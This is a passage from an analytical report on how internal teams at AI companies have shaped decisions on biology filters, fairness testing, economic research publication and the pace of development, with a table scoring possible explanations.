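The trial's other limitations could make its results either overstate or understate how much AI helps. The models ran without safety classifiers, so ordinary customers might have received less help than the participants did. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models date from mid-2025. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help a lot or hardly at all. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

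The case for precaution is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that a company's biology filters cost it $20 million a year, and that an epidemic started with the model's help would cost the world $100 billion. The filters are worth having if they reduce the yearly probability of such an epidemic by more than

$20 million / $100 billion = 0.02%,

or one in 5,000. No trial with 153 people could measure a risk that small, so waiting for proof would in practice mean having no filters.

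Critics can fairly reply that this reasoning justifies almost any safeguard if you assume a large enough disaster. Filters also obstruct legitimate biologists, and a company that adds one because it "can't rule out" a danger needs some idea of what would persuade it to remove it. The reasoning works best when a safeguard costs the company little and blocks a narrow range of requests. Biology filters seem to do both, since most customers never ask how to make a virus.

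Biology is therefore a fairly clear example of influence that didn't depend on the evidence. Safety staff got lasting safeguards without proof that a model helped novices, and they don't seem to have lost those safeguards after the later null result. Their rule was based on whether they could rule out a danger, and it is much easier to argue that a danger can't be ruled out than to show that it exists.

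### Fairness and the surveys of practitioners

Fairness teams had less success, even with harms that had already happened. Their strongest traceable effect is the routine testing that Deng and colleagues found in recent studies, in which some teams looked for bias when they were first deciding what to build. This is probably level 2, because the teams take part before the decision, but the interviews are mostly anonymous and don't link a particular product change to a particular team's advice.

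Surveys of practitioners suggest that law affects which concerns get attention. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared responsible AI concerns. Privacy came first in all four, which they link to privacy regulation. In studies from 2019 to 2022, developers raised privacy as their main concern and connected it with European and Californian privacy law.

The surveys differ on which priorities rank after privacy. Respondents in two surveys, from 2022 and 2023, placed fairness and transparency among the higher priorities. Those in two later surveys, from 2024 and 2025, ranked them below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility. The surveys covered different people in different settings, a limitation all four research teams acknowledge, so the results don't show that interest in fairness fell.

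One of the surveys also found that practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness ahead of a system's performance, while the public was more inclined to put safety and privacy first. So companies' neglect of fairness isn't simply a result of developers not caring about it.

In these studies, European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI and often attributed this to EU rules, which supports the legal explanation. But countries also differ in other ways, and one study of German practitioners credited the tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how a company is run. The surveys also measure what people consider important, and nobody has shown that a company's privacy staff win more arguments than its fairness staff.

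Discrimination law also covers fairness, at least in hiring, lending and similar fields, so a law alone can't be enough. Studies of finance, human resources and healthcare found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skill to do it. 80,000 Hours notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has investigated companies for using algorithms trained on biased data. Engineers who ask what score a model must reach still often get no answer, whereas a privacy lawyer can at least tell them whether the company had permission to collect the data.

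### Jobs and the OpenAI economists

It is hard to find any decision about AI's effect on jobs that an internal group changed. OpenAI has employed economists to study the subject, and the main public evidence about their influence is a dispute over what they were allowed to publish.

Before the dispute, OpenAI had moved its economic researchers under the executive responsible for the company's political standing. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. The team's economic researchers moved to the new chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, as Fortune (2024) reported. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran political strategist, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

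In 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing findings that made AI look bad for the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September and later joined METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message, which described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm".

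OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, gave the company's side in an internal memo shortly after Cunningham left. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it also puts AI into the world (quoted by Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*). This meant building solutions as well as publishing research.

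Kwon has a point, since a company that only published warnings about its own product would also be open to criticism. But building solutions doesn't require holding back findings, and other people need those findings to judge whether the solutions are large enough. OpenAI (2025) offered training in AI skills that September, while saying it couldn't predict "X jobs by Y date". That is honest, but a government planning for unemployment would want the company's unfavourable estimates as well as its courses.

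The evidence for suppression is limited. The articles in Gizmodo, eWeek and Futurism all rely on a single investigation by WIRED, which Landymore says drew on four sources. Cunningham himself appears to have co-authored the report that Landymore calls suspiciously glowing, since he co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*. OpenAI's economists also kept speaking in public. At an event in April 2026, OpenAI had its chief economist and a labour economist discuss AI's effects on work, including why some are hard to see in economic data.

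A company can mislead without banning the subject or publishing anything false. Imagine that its economists finish ten studies, five favourable to AI and five not, and it publishes all the favourable ones and one of the others. Readers then see favourable results in

5 / 6 ≈ 83%

of the studies, although the true share is 50%. To check for this, outsiders would need a list of the studies that OpenAI started, as well as those it published.

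How an issue is framed also affects how much influence these groups have. Chatterji's team found that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That is 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day, which an employer could use to get more done or to employ fewer people. OpenAI has a commercial reason to emphasise getting more done.

The company visibly uses this research to support its public case that AI is useful, which is level 1. Boswell would probably call this substantiating use. The level would be higher if the economists persuaded OpenAI to create its training programme, but there is no public evidence that they did.

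### The pace of development

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. The letter has been signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. Jasmine Wang, a researcher OpenAI later dismissed, guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all such employees.

On 12 September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Anthropic announced a training delay that autumn, which will last until at least January 2027 (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security and was moving more than a hundred other employees. It would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress by January,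 but smaller research projects continued in the meantime (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

The delay is a real decision, but the evidence that an internal group caused it is weak. In their letter, the employees asked for government action. They didn't ask any company to pause alone, and they explained why a single company would find that hard. The companies' endorsement of the letter is level 1. The delay would be level 3 if Anthropic's safety staff asked for it and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed because of their findings. In that case, the company's internal papers from October would probably show it.

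Amodei may also have had commercial reasons. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti has argued that, because each new model costs more than the last, a slower race could make it easier for investors to see how Anthropic will make money. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 16% on the day Amodei published his essay about the delay. But a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index on the same day, so the rise isn't a clean measure of what investors thought of the essay.

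UA.News reported in a longer Chinese version of its article that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether competition law would let AI companies slow down together. Amodei wants Congress to limit the pace of AI development by law. His proposals include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger new model to improve its successors.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, argues that business loses power over an issue as the public pays more attention to it. This could explain why company leaders started to discuss limits after avoiding the subject for years. But public attention might help executives more than researchers, because journalists are more likely to quote a chief executive's essay than a safety team's report.

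### Comparing the explanations

The table scores each issue from 0 to 2 on five proposed explanations for groups' influence. A higher score means conditions that should help a group, so a 2 for cost means acting costs the company little. The scores are judgements based on very few cases, and a well-informed reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Issue | Can the risk be measured? | Does an agency own the problem? | Is action cheap for the company? | Does a law apply? | Has there been a public incident? | Level of evidence for influence |
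|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fairness and discrimination | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Jobs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pace of development | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Biology scores only 1 for agency and law because, although governments have long controlled dangerous germs, no American agency can order changes to what a chatbot says about them. Jobs score 1 for incidents because layoffs are public but it is usually unclear whether AI caused them. The attack on Hugging Face counts under both cyberattack and loss of control, so those two scores aren't independent.

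Adding up the scores would be misleading. Fairness would get 8 points and biology 5, although the evidence of influence is much stronger for biology. A law, an agency and a history of scandals evidently don't guarantee a group much influence, and a group can have influence without an incident if the company has agreed in advance how to respond to a test result.

The cost of acting fits the evidence best. The issue with the cheapest action has level 4 evidence, and the two with the most expensive action have level 1. Some of this fit may come from hindsight, because an action is easier to describe as cheap once a company has taken it. Cost also can't explain why loss of control did better than fairness, since both score 1 on cost. OpenAI's recent incidents and the approaching replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra may explain the difference.

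The table also has too few rows to separate the explanations statistically. A standard model would predict the level of influence from

level = b₀ + b₁ × measurement + b₂ × agency + b₃ × cost + b₄ × law + b₅ × incident.

It has six unknown numbers and there are six issues, so it would fit these scores perfectly even if the levels in the last column were random.

Historical examples suggest that incidents affect timing more than who gets heard. 80,000 Hours notes that Congress passed the Patriot Act a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. These cases are hand-picked, and cigarette makers had far more at stake than most opponents of the Patriot Act, so what opponents stood to lose may explain the difference in speed as much as the attacks do.

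We could learn more from an issue where the cost of safeguards changed but little else did. Biology might become such a case if drug companies became major customers and complained that the filters were blocking their research. If AI companies kept the filters despite losing sales, cost would look less important than it does now. If they weakened the filters without new evidence that the models were safe, that would show that their biology teams' lasting influence had depended on the safeguards costing little.
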